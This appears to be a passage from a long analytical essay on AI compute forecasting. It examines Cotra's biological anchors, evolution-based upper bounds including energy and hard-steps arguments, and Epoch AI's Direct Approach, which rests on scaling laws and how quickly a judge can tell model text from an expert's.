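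A larger problem is that H depends on how developers train the model as well as on the task. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, points out that a developer can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. Language models already learn this way, first by predicting one token at a time and then from feedback on whole answers. Putting the full length of the final task into the formula will therefore overestimate the compute. The researcher tentatively thinks that nobody can measure H well enough to improve on Cotra's broad ranges, though perhaps forecasters should lean towards the short end.

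Evaluators now also measure the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, which is a different quantity from H. A system that learns from feedback every few seconds could still work for days if its short-range skills carry over to longer tasks. But according to AI Futures Project, people usually do better on a hard task when they spend more time on it, while the scores of AI systems level off on tasks beyond their range. This would be expected if some long-range skills need long-range training, but it doesn't show how much they need, which affects the training cost.

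### The genome anchor

The human genome contains about 7.5e8 bytes of information, far too little to list the strength of every synapse. Evolution selected among small genomes that grow into large brains, and perhaps engineers could do something similar. In her genome anchor, Cotra kept F at 1e16 but set the number of parameters at 7.5e8, one for each byte. Because this kind of training would imitate evolution, she used horizons of 1 to 32 years. Her median estimate was about 3e33 FLOP, roughly 30,000 times less than the long-horizon estimate.

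Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. Each parameter would have to control more than ten million operations per subjective second, compared with at most 1,000 in her brain-sized network. Such compact designs would be very useful because models with fewer parameters need less data, but researchers hadn't found any that worked well. They also didn't know whether standard training could search through them. Shah ignored the anchor because he saw no reason to expect the usual scaling laws to hold for such a different kind of model.

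Cotra found another reading more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary network and the genome only indicates how many long-horizon data points it needs. But this would make meta-learning cheap. Mice have genomes about the same size as ours, so the video game learner should have needed only 7.5e8 data points and cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex new skills quickly, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

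In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that the genome is comparable to the code engineers write to train a model, not to the trained model's parameters. A person's lifetime of learning then corresponds to the training run, and the adult mind to the trained model. On this view, the genome's 7.5e8 bytes might limit how complicated the learning algorithm has to be, but they don't indicate how many parameters the trained model needs. Engineers, rather than evolution, would write the algorithm. If they needed a hundred attempts, each using the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime, the total would be 1e26 FLOP.

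Byrnes argues that automated search works best for programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rest on a few general principles, and people designed all the well-known ones. He accepts that GPT-3 learns in a limited sense as it processes text, and that training gave it this ability, but he doesn't think this kind of learning will be enough. In Cotra's anchor, training has to find a compact learner that picks up its knowledge afterwards, as a child does. Byrnes and Cotra disagree about whether engineers or an automated search will produce the learning algorithm for general AI.

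### Would a brain-sized network work like a brain?

The neural network estimates depend on the premise that a brain-sized network, trained by present methods on enough data, would be about as capable as a brain. The brain shows that a system of that size can be generally capable, but not that present methods would produce one. Cotra's formula can't settle this, because it gives only the data needed to train a network of a given size and has no term for human-level performance.

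At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the short-horizon median allows 1e15 subjective seconds of experience, or about a million human lifetimes. Cotra's premise was that this much experience would make up for a much less efficient way of learning. Her comparisons with bees offer some support, but they rest on her impressions of systems that do very different things, and they involve models more than a thousand times smaller than the one she had in mind. The largest known training run is still about 20,000 times smaller than her short-horizon median, so nobody has tested the premise directly.

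The assumption about brain size could also fail in the other direction, if a much smaller network turned out to be enough. Shah notes that a model could be transformative while being superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and would probably be cheaper to build. This would make the estimates poor forecasts but wouldn't weaken them as upper bounds, because an upper bound only requires that a brain-sized network be large enough.

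### Which figures can serve as upper bounds

All four figures are medians, so the requirement could easily be higher. The genome figure also depends on a kind of model that nobody knows how to build, so it can't be an upper bound on the compute that present methods would need.

The long-horizon figure of 1e38 comes closest to a soft upper bound. Shah calls this route a conservative default because developers could train on long tasks but will probably find a method that needs less compute. Someone who accepts the premise and considers the shorter horizons plausible would put most of their probability below 1e38.

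A more cautious forecaster could set H at a billion seconds, the top of Cotra's range and longer than our ancestors took to grow up and reproduce. The formula gives 6.5e39 FLOP with her constants and 6e40 with Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters. Both figures depend on a guess about the size of the model, so neither is a hard bound. If the network had to be ten times larger, F and P would both rise tenfold, and the first figure would rise 63-fold to 4e41.

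## Evolution as an upper bound

A forecaster who starts from a brain-sized network has to guess how large the network must be and how well it will learn. Evolution offers a way to avoid both guesses. The first animals with neurons could do very little, and natural selection, a process without planning or understanding, turned some of their descendants into people. An estimate of all of evolution's computation would cover the design of the brain as well as learning within a lifetime, so engineers wouldn't need to copy anything from a newborn's brain.

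The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection produced general intelligence, though it had no foresight.
2. Forecasters can estimate how much computation this took.
3. With that much compute, people could do at least as well as natural selection did.
4. The compute requirement is therefore no higher than the estimate.

Earlier versions of the argument gave no numerical estimate. Moravec pointed out in 1976 that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible long before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals should give AI researchers similar confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people could probably do the same before long.

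Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. The first treats evolution's success in producing intelligence as evidence that the problem isn't extremely hard, and leaves engineers to find their own solution. The second proposes that engineers run evolution on a computer using a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly makes varied copies of a set of candidates, scores each one with a fitness function, and keeps the best to copy again. Only the second argument gives an amount of compute, and whether that amount is relevant to deep learning is a separate question.

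### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom began their count with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. They left out organisms without nervous systems because computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. This excludes most living things, since the world contains about 5e30 bacteria and other simple cells but only about 1e19 insects.

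If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 1e5, there would be 1e24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten, giving 1e25, to allow for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 1e7 of them, with fewer than 1e18 neurons altogether.

The compute needed for each neuron ranges from about 1 FLOP/s, for programs that treat groups of neurons as units, to about 1e10, for models that divide each neuron into many compartments. A billion years is about 3e16 seconds, so:

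1e25 neurons × (1 to 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron) × 3e16 seconds = 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP

The paper estimates that a computer would need to run at 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s to simulate the billion years of evolution in one year. These figures are speeds, though they are easy to mistake for total compute. The upper figure fits the paper's inputs, but the lower one should be 1e34. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap.

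### Cotra's figure of 1e41

Cotra started the clock when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago, and rounded this to 1e16 seconds. She assumed that the typical animal over that period was something like a nematode, a tiny worm. Around 1e21 nematodes are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she allowed each worm 1e4 FLOP/s:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

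Today's seven billion people perform 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the 1e25 FLOP/s of all the nematodes. But for almost all of those 600 million years there were no people, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same.

Evolution's compute is also sometimes put at 1e43 or 1e45 FLOP, but Cotra's inputs give neither figure. One way to get 1e43 is to start with a worm whose 302 neurons perform 1e4 FLOP/s in total, or about 33 FLOP/s each. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 1e25 neurons would perform about 1e43 FLOP in a billion years. The 1e45 figure comes from a calculation based on energy.

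Cotra spent less time on this estimate than on any of her others. She thought it might be too low because it leaves out the cells that came before true neurons. In an animal with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might also take more compute than simulating the nervous system. But she expected people to be more efficient than evolution, which would make the figure too high. She left it at 1e41, assuming that the omissions and the likely efficiency gains would roughly cancel out.

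### Could people do as well as natural selection?

Cotra gave two examples of waste in evolution that a developer could avoid. Animal populations were probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs, because their size depended on how many animals the surroundings could support. Natural selection is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die in a flood while a duller one survives. A developer can test the ability they want directly and repeatedly.

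Shulman and Bostrom list further kinds of waste. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often favoured smaller ones, especially where animals died too young to benefit much from learning. The same fatal mutations kept recurring. A developer might also be able to judge a candidate from a short test, without simulating its whole life. They thought avoiding such waste could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to choose between these figures.

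That range is too wide to produce a better estimate. But the argument assumes only that people can match natural selection, so any saving provides a margin of safety.

AI research offers some support for treating evolution as an upper bound. Researchers have used vastly less compute than evolution did to build systems that recognise objects and control movement, abilities that natural selection strongly favoured. By Cotra's estimate, evolution performed more computation every second than AlphaStar's entire training run used. At that rate, Grok 4's training run used about as much computation as evolution performed in 50 seconds.

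In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review of criticisms of Cotra's estimate, Ahuja and Schmidt treat this kind of comparison as a reason to doubt the estimate. If it were a good guide, GPT-4 should only be about as capable as what a few seconds of nematode evolution produced. GPT-4 is far more capable than that, which is a serious problem for 1e41 FLOP as a best guess, but not as an upper bound. However, engineers designed AlphaStar's network and gave it a game with a clear winner, so its success shows that people can produce some abilities with little compute, not that they could produce general capability with 1e41 FLOP.

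Jennifer Lin, one of the critics in the review, argues that compute isn't enough, because a search also needs a set of possible designs that includes a good one. Evolution explored brains with elaborate feedback loops and wiring that changes during an animal's life. Lin thinks researchers don't yet know how to specify such a large and varied set. Eric Baum argued in 2004 that the way genomes are organised, which is older than neurons, helps evolution find useful designs. A genetic algorithm that started with something much worse than DNA might fail even with 1e41 FLOP, and counting neurons wouldn't reveal the problem.

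### The cost of the environment

Cotra's calculation includes the compute needed to simulate animals' brains but not their environment. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that rerunning evolution would require simulating both, because neurons need something to respond to.

The extra compute depends on how detailed the surroundings must be. Ahuja and Schmidt worked out two of Sempere's examples. A computer able to run the video game Minecraft, at 5e11 FLOP/s, would add about 5e27 FLOP if it ran for a billion years. The computer used for one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would add 4e29 FLOP. Both are negligible beside 1e41 FLOP, but the Minecraft figure assumes a single game, which is a very small environment for 1e21 worms.

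Suppose instead that the developer uses as much compute to simulate the surroundings as to simulate the brains, which raises the total to 2e41 FLOP. The compute for the surroundings would be enough for one Minecraft-grade computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, but each of those patches would contain about 50 million worms. Giving every worm its own Minecraft-grade computer would raise the total to 5e48 FLOP.

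Elsewhere in her report, Cotra had considered how much compute the training environments would need, and she expected the model to use most of the total. Text, images and code take almost no compute to supply. Abstract mathematical problems might take little compute to generate and still be demanding enough to train a very intelligent system. Even in video games, running the player took about as much compute as running the game, and she saw no reason for the game's share to grow. She thought environments that need little compute would probably be enough, but she wasn't confident.

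Her reply works better for AI systems trained on text than for a rerun of evolution. The only evidence that natural selection can produce general intelligence comes from Earth. A developer who replaces Earth's environment with simple games saves a great deal of compute but can no longer point to evolution as proof that the method works. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning could work better than a natural one, which is plausible but untested. They also considered putting the evolving programs into robots, with the real world as the environment, but important stages might then take millions of years.

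*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an online essay, argues for simulating far more than Cotra did. During a person's life, activity in the brain improves the brain, so it makes sense to count what neurons do. Over many generations, the thing that improves is DNA. An animal's heart, gut and surroundings affect whether its DNA survives just as its brain does, so the essay sees no reason to count neurons alone. It proposes simulating molecules, and allows one operation per second for each atom:

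1e28 atoms per person × 1e10 people × 1e6 for other life and the environment × 1e16 seconds = 1e60 FLOP

The essay gives the answer as 1e70, apparently by mistake, since its factors multiply to 1e60. Even 1e60 is 19 orders of magnitude above Cotra's estimate. One operation per second is much too low, as the essay acknowledges, because every atom affects the atoms around it.

The essay's weakest point is its claim that a simulation of evolution has to model molecules. An animal's gut affects its survival, but a programmer could replace the gut with a rule for how much energy each meal provides. Nobody knows how much the simulation could be simplified in this way before evolution stopped producing intelligence. According to the essay, AI developers probably won't need anything like 1e60 FLOP, because they already have brains to study.

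### Counting energy instead

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, avoided the question of which organisms to count by treating the whole Earth as a computer with a limited energy supply. The Earth absorbs about 4e24 joules from the sun each year. By Landauer's principle, that is enough to erase about 1e47 bits a year at a temperature of 3 kelvin, just above absolute zero. Erdil then made several reductions, as Ahuja and Schmidt report:

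| Reason for the reduction | Divide by |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin | 100 |
| Each FLOP probably takes many bit erasures | 100 to 1,000 |
| Physical systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Most of the energy played no part in evolution | 100 to 1,000 |

Together these remove between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil's result was 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

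Ahuja and Schmidt kept the energy supply but replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human. They divided a brain's power use by its FLOP/s to get the energy it needs for each operation, then repeated the calculation with all the food a person eats, since a brain can't work without a body. People should get more computation from a joule than the Earth does on average, because most sunlight only warms the air, land and sea. Converting the Earth's energy at the human rate should therefore give an overestimate, as an upper bound requires. They got 6e40 FLOP using the brain's energy and about 1.8e40 using food, and suggested 1.8e40 as a replacement for Cotra's 1e41.

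The close agreement with Cotra is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends mainly on what fraction of the Earth's absorbed energy is counted, and that fraction is about as hard to estimate as the number of worms. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, all the energy the Earth absorbed in a billion years would give 2e47 FLOP. A result of 6e40 therefore implies counting only about one joule in three million, while Erdil counted between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. Ahuja and Schmidt's own range for the food calculation runs from 1.8e35 to their upper bound, with a best guess of 1.8e37. They also warn that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so Sempere's objection still applies.

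At the energy efficiency of the Grok 4 run, 1e41 FLOP would take as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the sun in about 56,000 years. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it useful for setting limits on a forecast.

### How many attempts did it take?

All these calculations measure the computation behind one success. They don't show how many times evolution would have to run, on average, to succeed once.

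Suppose that life exists on 1e22 planets. If one in ten of them eventually produces general intelligence, a developer who simulated the Earth's history would need about ten attempts, or 1e42 FLOP at Cotra's figure of 1e41 FLOP per attempt. If only one planet in 1e20 does, the developer would need about 1e20 attempts, or 1e61 FLOP. About 100 planets would still have intelligent life, and everyone on them would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, so people on Earth would see a success in either case. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for anyone to observe anything partly determine what they observe.

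Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two leading answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so you can't infer from its evolution here whether it evolves often or rarely.

Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour theories on which more observers exist. In the example, intelligence arises on 1e21 planets if it is common and on 100 if it is rare. If each of these planets has about the same number of observers like us, your existence raises the odds of the common case over the rare one by a factor of 1e19. That would nearly always preserve the upper bound, but the assumption has strange consequences. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely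 many observers like themselves has to become certain of it. People who reject the assumption for this reason need evidence that would differ depending on how easily intelligence evolves.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, provides some evidence of this kind. Observers are certain to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food. Elephants, whose ancestors split from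 ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to the great apes in intelligence.

Several lineages evolved roughly crow-level intelligence from a wormlike ancestor, so this part of the path was probably not very hard. If it had taken extraordinary luck, the Earth should have only one such lineage. Shulman says in a set of slides that this leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from crows or chimpanzees to people may be hard, or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually good design that its descendants could build on.

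Animals outside the human line provide little evidence about the step to human-level intelligence, because none of them reached it. Their failure doesn't show that the step is hard. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool user and driven many species to extinction, so the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second from doing so.

Luck that came before the common ancestor is harder to rule out, because all these lineages would have shared it. For example, eyes evolved separately in many animals, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Neurons might depend on similar luck. The lineages also shared a planet, and its geology or climate may have been unusually favourable, though such advantages probably matter less to a programmer reproducing evolution on a computer.

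A crow's intelligence may also be the wrong kind. Chess programs beat people at chess, but researchers can't easily extend them to other tasks. If the brains of octopuses and crows have similar limits, evolving them may have been much easier than evolving a brain that could lead to general intelligence.

### Evidence from timing

The timing of human evolution gives a rough limit on how many strokes of luck it involved. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the reasoning with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Most attempts fail, but in those that succeed, the three hardest locks seem to take about the same time, roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours each, and a similar amount of time is left at the end. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take about as long as the other hard locks in a successful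 attempt.

A hard step in evolution is one that would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years, and humans appeared with about a billion years left. If the gaps between hard steps are about as long as the time left over, there can't have been many hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

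Some of the timing evidence suggests that intelligence is hard to evolve. Brandon Carter, a physicist, argued in 1983 that the time intelligence typically takes to evolve is unrelated to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, people would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter took their late appearance to suggest that the typical time is far longer than a planet lasts, so most planets never produce intelligence.

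The number of hard steps affects the compute needed because a simulation can keep running past the point when a star would make a real planet uninhabitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all in time t is proportional to t^n, as long as that chance is small. Running one simulation for longer can therefore take much less compute than running many short ones.

Hanson's main scenario has six hard steps, and one in 1e20 planets produces a civilisation that spreads through space. If a planet's chance of producing general intelligence is also one in 1e20, a developer could make success likely by running a simulation about 2,000 times longer (10^(20/6)). That raises Cotra's figure to 2e44 FLOP, compared with 1e61 for separate attempts. With three hard steps, the run would have to be about 5 million times longer, bringing the total to 5e47 FLOP. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil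 combined Hanson's model with the advantage of longer runs and concluded that the selection effect probably adds no more than six orders of magnitude.

Erdil also suggested a reason to add nothing for hard steps, which should be about 300 million years apart on average. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed in the last 10 million years, there was probably no hard step among them. But this argument holds only if developers can supply everything that evolved earlier, including neurons and whatever made the wormlike ancestor's nervous system such a good starting point.

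### Raising the figure or removing the bound

Sempere's objection raises the upper bound but doesn't remove it. The increase could be anywhere from negligible to seven or eight orders of magnitude, with the high end applying if each worm needs its own detailed world. If molecules must be simulated, the bound rises to at least 1e60, which is far too high to be much use in a forecast.

Lin's objection would remove the bound if developers could use only designs they know how to specify. In principle, they could avoid this restriction by simulating DNA and the chemistry that turns it into a brain, so that the set of designs came from nature. The compute needed would then be closer to 1e60 than to 1e41.

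The selection effect is different because simulating evolution in more detail doesn't overcome it. Even a simulation of every atom would only have the same odds of producing intelligence as the Earth had, and nobody knows those odds. If there were several hard steps, a chance of one in 10^20 adds a few orders of magnitude to the compute needed. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, the chance is one in 10^1000, and a single run with six hard steps would have to be about 10^167 times longer. The evidence from animals and timing makes it unlikely that much of the luck came after the first nervous systems, but it can't exclude one extremely improbable step before them.

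How much this matters depends on what engineers have to evolve. They already have artificial neurons and can train large networks of them, so they may not need to repeat whatever happened before the wormlike ancestor. For someone who accepts this and expects that simple, low-compute environments would be enough, 1e41 is a reasonable soft upper bound, and Cotra gave only about a 10% chance that the requirement is higher. Someone who doubts that such environments would be enough, or suspects that evolution got lucky a few times along the way, could use something like 1e48. Anyone who thinks real neurons have a rare and essential feature that artificial ones lack can't get a bound from evolution.

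## Bounds derived from deep learning itself

A forecaster who doubts the estimates from brains and evolution can instead start from the systems that AI developers already build. One way is to extrapolate the scaling law for language models to the point where their writing would pass for an expert's. Another is to ask what researchers could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times more compute.

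Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, took the first route. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls their method the Direct Approach. They assume that if a skilled judge can't tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert, because any shortcoming would help the judge tell them apart. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, relies on a similar assumption.

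Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program from another grandmaster. Most games end long before that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. The compute used to train it is then an upper bound on the compute needed for grandmaster chess. The true requirement could be much lower, because a program can play well without playing like a person.

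### From loss to a judge's verdict

A perfect model of human writing would still have some loss, which information theorists call the entropy of the text. Any further loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones:

loss = entropy + KL divergence

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the irreducible loss E in the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β as the entropy, so the other two terms add up to the KL divergence.

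This number determines how quickly an ideal judge can identify the writer. The judge knows how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token next. She starts with even odds. If a human was twice as likely as the model to write the first token, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of a human. If a human was 1.5 times as likely to write the second token and 3 times as likely to write the third, the odds reach 9 to 1, and she is 90% sure that a human wrote the text.

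The logarithms of these ratios add up, and when a human is writing, their average per token is the KL divergence. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is wrong a tenth of the time, so on average she stops with 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 units of evidence in the right direction. An ideal judge therefore needs about 1.76 / KL tokens.

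Real judges don't know the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs some constant multiple of the ideal judge's tokens, which they call the slowdown. A slowdown of 50 has the same effect as noticing only a fiftieth of the evidence. So:

tokens a human judge needs ≈ 1.76 × slowdown / KL divergence

### A worked example

For a judge with a slowdown of 50 to need at least 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, to reach 90% confidence, the KL divergence can be at most 1.76 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.0088. Chinchilla's is about 0.25 by the constants Hoffmann's group published, so the same judge would identify it within about 360 tokens.

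A developer uses the least compute by dividing the 0.0088 between the model-size term and the data term in the ratio β to α. With the printed constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the terms are 0.00397 and 0.00482:

N = (406.4 / 0.00397)^(1/0.34) ≈ 5.4e14 parameters

D = (410.7 / 0.00482)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.1e17 tokens

training compute = 6 × N × D ≈ 1.3e33 FLOP

The constants matter a great deal at this distance from the original data. Besides the program that stopped too early, Besiroglu and colleagues, a group that included Barnett, found a problem with rounding. Comments in the source file of the Hoffmann paper give β as 0.2849, which the published text rounds to 0.28. Here is the same calculation with all three sets of constants:

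| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's group, as printed | 5.4e14 | 4.1e17 | 1.3e33 |
| Hoffmann's group, unrounded | 5.7e14 | 2.1e17 | 7e32 |
| Refitted | 2.9e14 | 3.5e15 | 6e30 |

The refit cuts the compute by a factor of about 220 compared with the printed constants, mostly because the model needs about a hundredth as much text. Compared with the unrounded constants, the factor is about 120.

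The refitted constants are probably closer to the truth. They imply that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's group used and had also found by two other methods. The original constants imply about 70. But the blog Shape of Code found errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted the data for the refit from the published chart.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies how AI might develop, ran a version of Epoch AI's forecasting code with the refitted constants and got earlier dates for transformative AI. The dates were earlier still when the group used a fit that included five outliers that Besiroglu's team had left out.

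### Why length costs so much

Making the text ten times longer requires cutting the KL divergence to a tenth, so both terms in the scaling law must shrink tenfold. With the printed constants, that takes 10^(1/0.34), or about 870, times as many parameters and 10^(1/0.28), or about 3,700, times as many tokens. Training compute rises by the product of these factors, about 3.2 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. With the refitted constants, the factors are 750 for parameters and 540 for tokens, and compute rises by 5.6 orders of magnitude.

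The slowdown has just as strong an effect, in the other direction. This is the compute needed for 10,000 tokens with different judges:

| Slowdown | Printed constants (FLOP) | Refitted constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5e37 | 5e34 |
| 50 | 1e33 | 6e30 |
| 250 | 4e28 | 7e26 |

The last figure is about one and a half times the compute of Grok 4's training run. The most and least demanding cases in the table differ by almost 11 orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured the slowdown well enough to rule out either case.

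Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure this slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Researchers could then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need. The experiment would also show whether the slowdown is the same for different kinds of text.

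In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) made a rough estimate of the slowdown using an online game called "Human or Not?". Players chatted for two minutes, then guessed whether they had talked to a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time, after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with how much an ideal judge should have learned from the same amount of GPT-4 text, and got a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. However, some of the bots ran on other models. If their text was less human than GPT-4's, an ideal judge would have learned more from it, and the true slowdown is higher.

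Any estimate of this kind also depends on the scaling law, which partly cancels the effect of the refit. Suppose people need 200 tokens to identify Chinchilla. The printed constants then imply a slowdown of 28. The refitted constants put Chinchilla closer to human writing, so they imply that people are better judges, with a slowdown of only 18. For 10,000 tokens, the printed constants then give 6e34 FLOP and the refitted ones 2e33, so the refit lowers the answer by a factor of about 30 instead of 220.

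### The authors' distribution

Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues at Epoch AI to estimate both inputs. The averaged answers gave a 70% chance of a slowdown between 10 and 290, and a 70% chance of a required length between about 3,000 and 140,000 tokens. With the printed constants, the medians give about 1e35 FLOP. If the two inputs are independent, the middle 70% of the resulting distribution runs from roughly 1e28 to 1e42 FLOP.

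They had criticised Cotra's estimate for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but the middle 90% of their own estimate spans about 23. They argued that their method was still an improvement because experiments could narrow the range. For example, researchers could apply it to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare the predicted compute with what human-level programs used.

Some of the distribution fell below 1e25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, even though no transformative system existed. They used a statistical model of past training runs to reduce the probability of figures somewhat above 1e25 as well as those below it, because deleting only the lower part would have left a strange jump at 1e25 from no chance to a substantial one.

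Epoch AI later built the method into an interactive forecast, using similar guesses and the original constants. In July 2023 it added an adjustment to bring the upper bound closer to a best guess. The adjustment reduced each figure's distance from 1e25, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of what it had been, so 1e35 became about 1e32. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if language models remained the dominant approach.

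Barnett also gave a personal "hard" upper bound of 1e40 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. His central estimate was between 1e30 and 1e35. He suggested estimating the slowdown from how long a text Chinchilla could write before it stopped making sense. Someone who thinks the model could write a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50, then find the compute for a text as long as a scientific paper.

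The 1e40 figure isn't strictly a hard bound, even for someone who accepts all the premises. Fooling an ideal judge, with a slowdown of 1, over 10,000 tokens would take 2e40 FLOP with the refitted constants and 2e44 with the printed ones. Three months later, in his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett gave a soft bound of 1e35. That figure includes two orders of magnitude he suggested adding in case scientific writing is harder to learn than the web text behind the scaling law.

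### Would indistinguishable text show competence?

Assuming a slower judge lowers the bound but makes it less convincing that the model is competent. Suppose a model writes exactly like an expert except at certain steps of an argument, where the expert is always right and the model chooses at random between a right and a wrong step. Each of these steps adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total KL divergence. With a slowdown of 50, the allowance for a 10,000-token paper is 88, so the model could choose at random at 127 steps and get about half of them wrong.

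No expert would accept such a paper, so a slowdown of 50 must be far too high for mistakes of this kind. That figure may be reasonable for subtle differences in word choice, which people are bad at noticing and which matter little for competence. The formula treats both kinds of evidence alike.

*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) raised the related problem that a model's work might be nearly perfect apart from an occasional obvious giveaway, like malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. Sempere also doubted that people are just slower versions of an ideal judge, because they could learn how slow they are and correct for it, and because they sometimes take evidence as pointing the wrong way. He liked the approach overall and recommended publishing it, but described its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

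Another gap in the derivation is that Liu treats two different quantities as about equal once a model is close to human. The model's loss measures how improbable human writing is under the model, but a judge needs to know how improbable the model's writing would be from a human. If a model occasionally writes something no expert ever would, its loss may barely change, even though a single such sentence is enough for a judge to identify the model.

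Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to have tools and unlimited time, which would help with finding hidden errors. This makes it safer to infer that a model that passes is competent, but such a judge would have a low slowdown, which steeply raises the compute needed. A forecaster has to assume the same judge when defending that inference and when calculating the compute.

Judges who see only the text also can't assess everything that makes research good. A model could write a convincing report of an experiment that nobody ran, and a judge who can't repeat the experiment might not find out. Barnett accepted that science requires more than good reasoning. He intended the method to estimate the compute needed for reliable reasoning over long stretches, and used papers as a simple example.

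The length of a paper may be a poor guide to the length of that reasoning. A mathematician might fill notebooks with failed attempts before writing a ten-page proof. If the relevant length is 100,000 tokens, the estimate in the worked example rises from 6e30 to about 2e36 FLOP with the refitted constants, and from 1e33 to 4e39 FLOP with the printed ones.

### Extrapolating far beyond the data

Even with the refitted constants, the model in the worked example is 18,000 times larger than any that Hoffmann's group used to fit the scaling law, and it trains on 7,000 times as much text. Any forecast based on scaling laws depends on whether loss keeps falling along the same curve so far beyond the fitted data, but the Direct Approach also depends on the exact loss at which the curve levels off.

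The worked example requires a model within 0.0088 of the true entropy of text. The standard error on the refitted E is 0.03, more than three times as large. The losses that Besiroglu's team recovered from the colours of the published chart are accurate only to about 0.01.

This uncertainty could remove the bound. E is the limit for one family of models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the entropy of human writing could be lower. If the entropy were 0.03 below E, the KL divergence could never fall below 0.03. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would then identify the model after about 2,900 tokens, however much compute went into training it, so this type of model could never reach the target.

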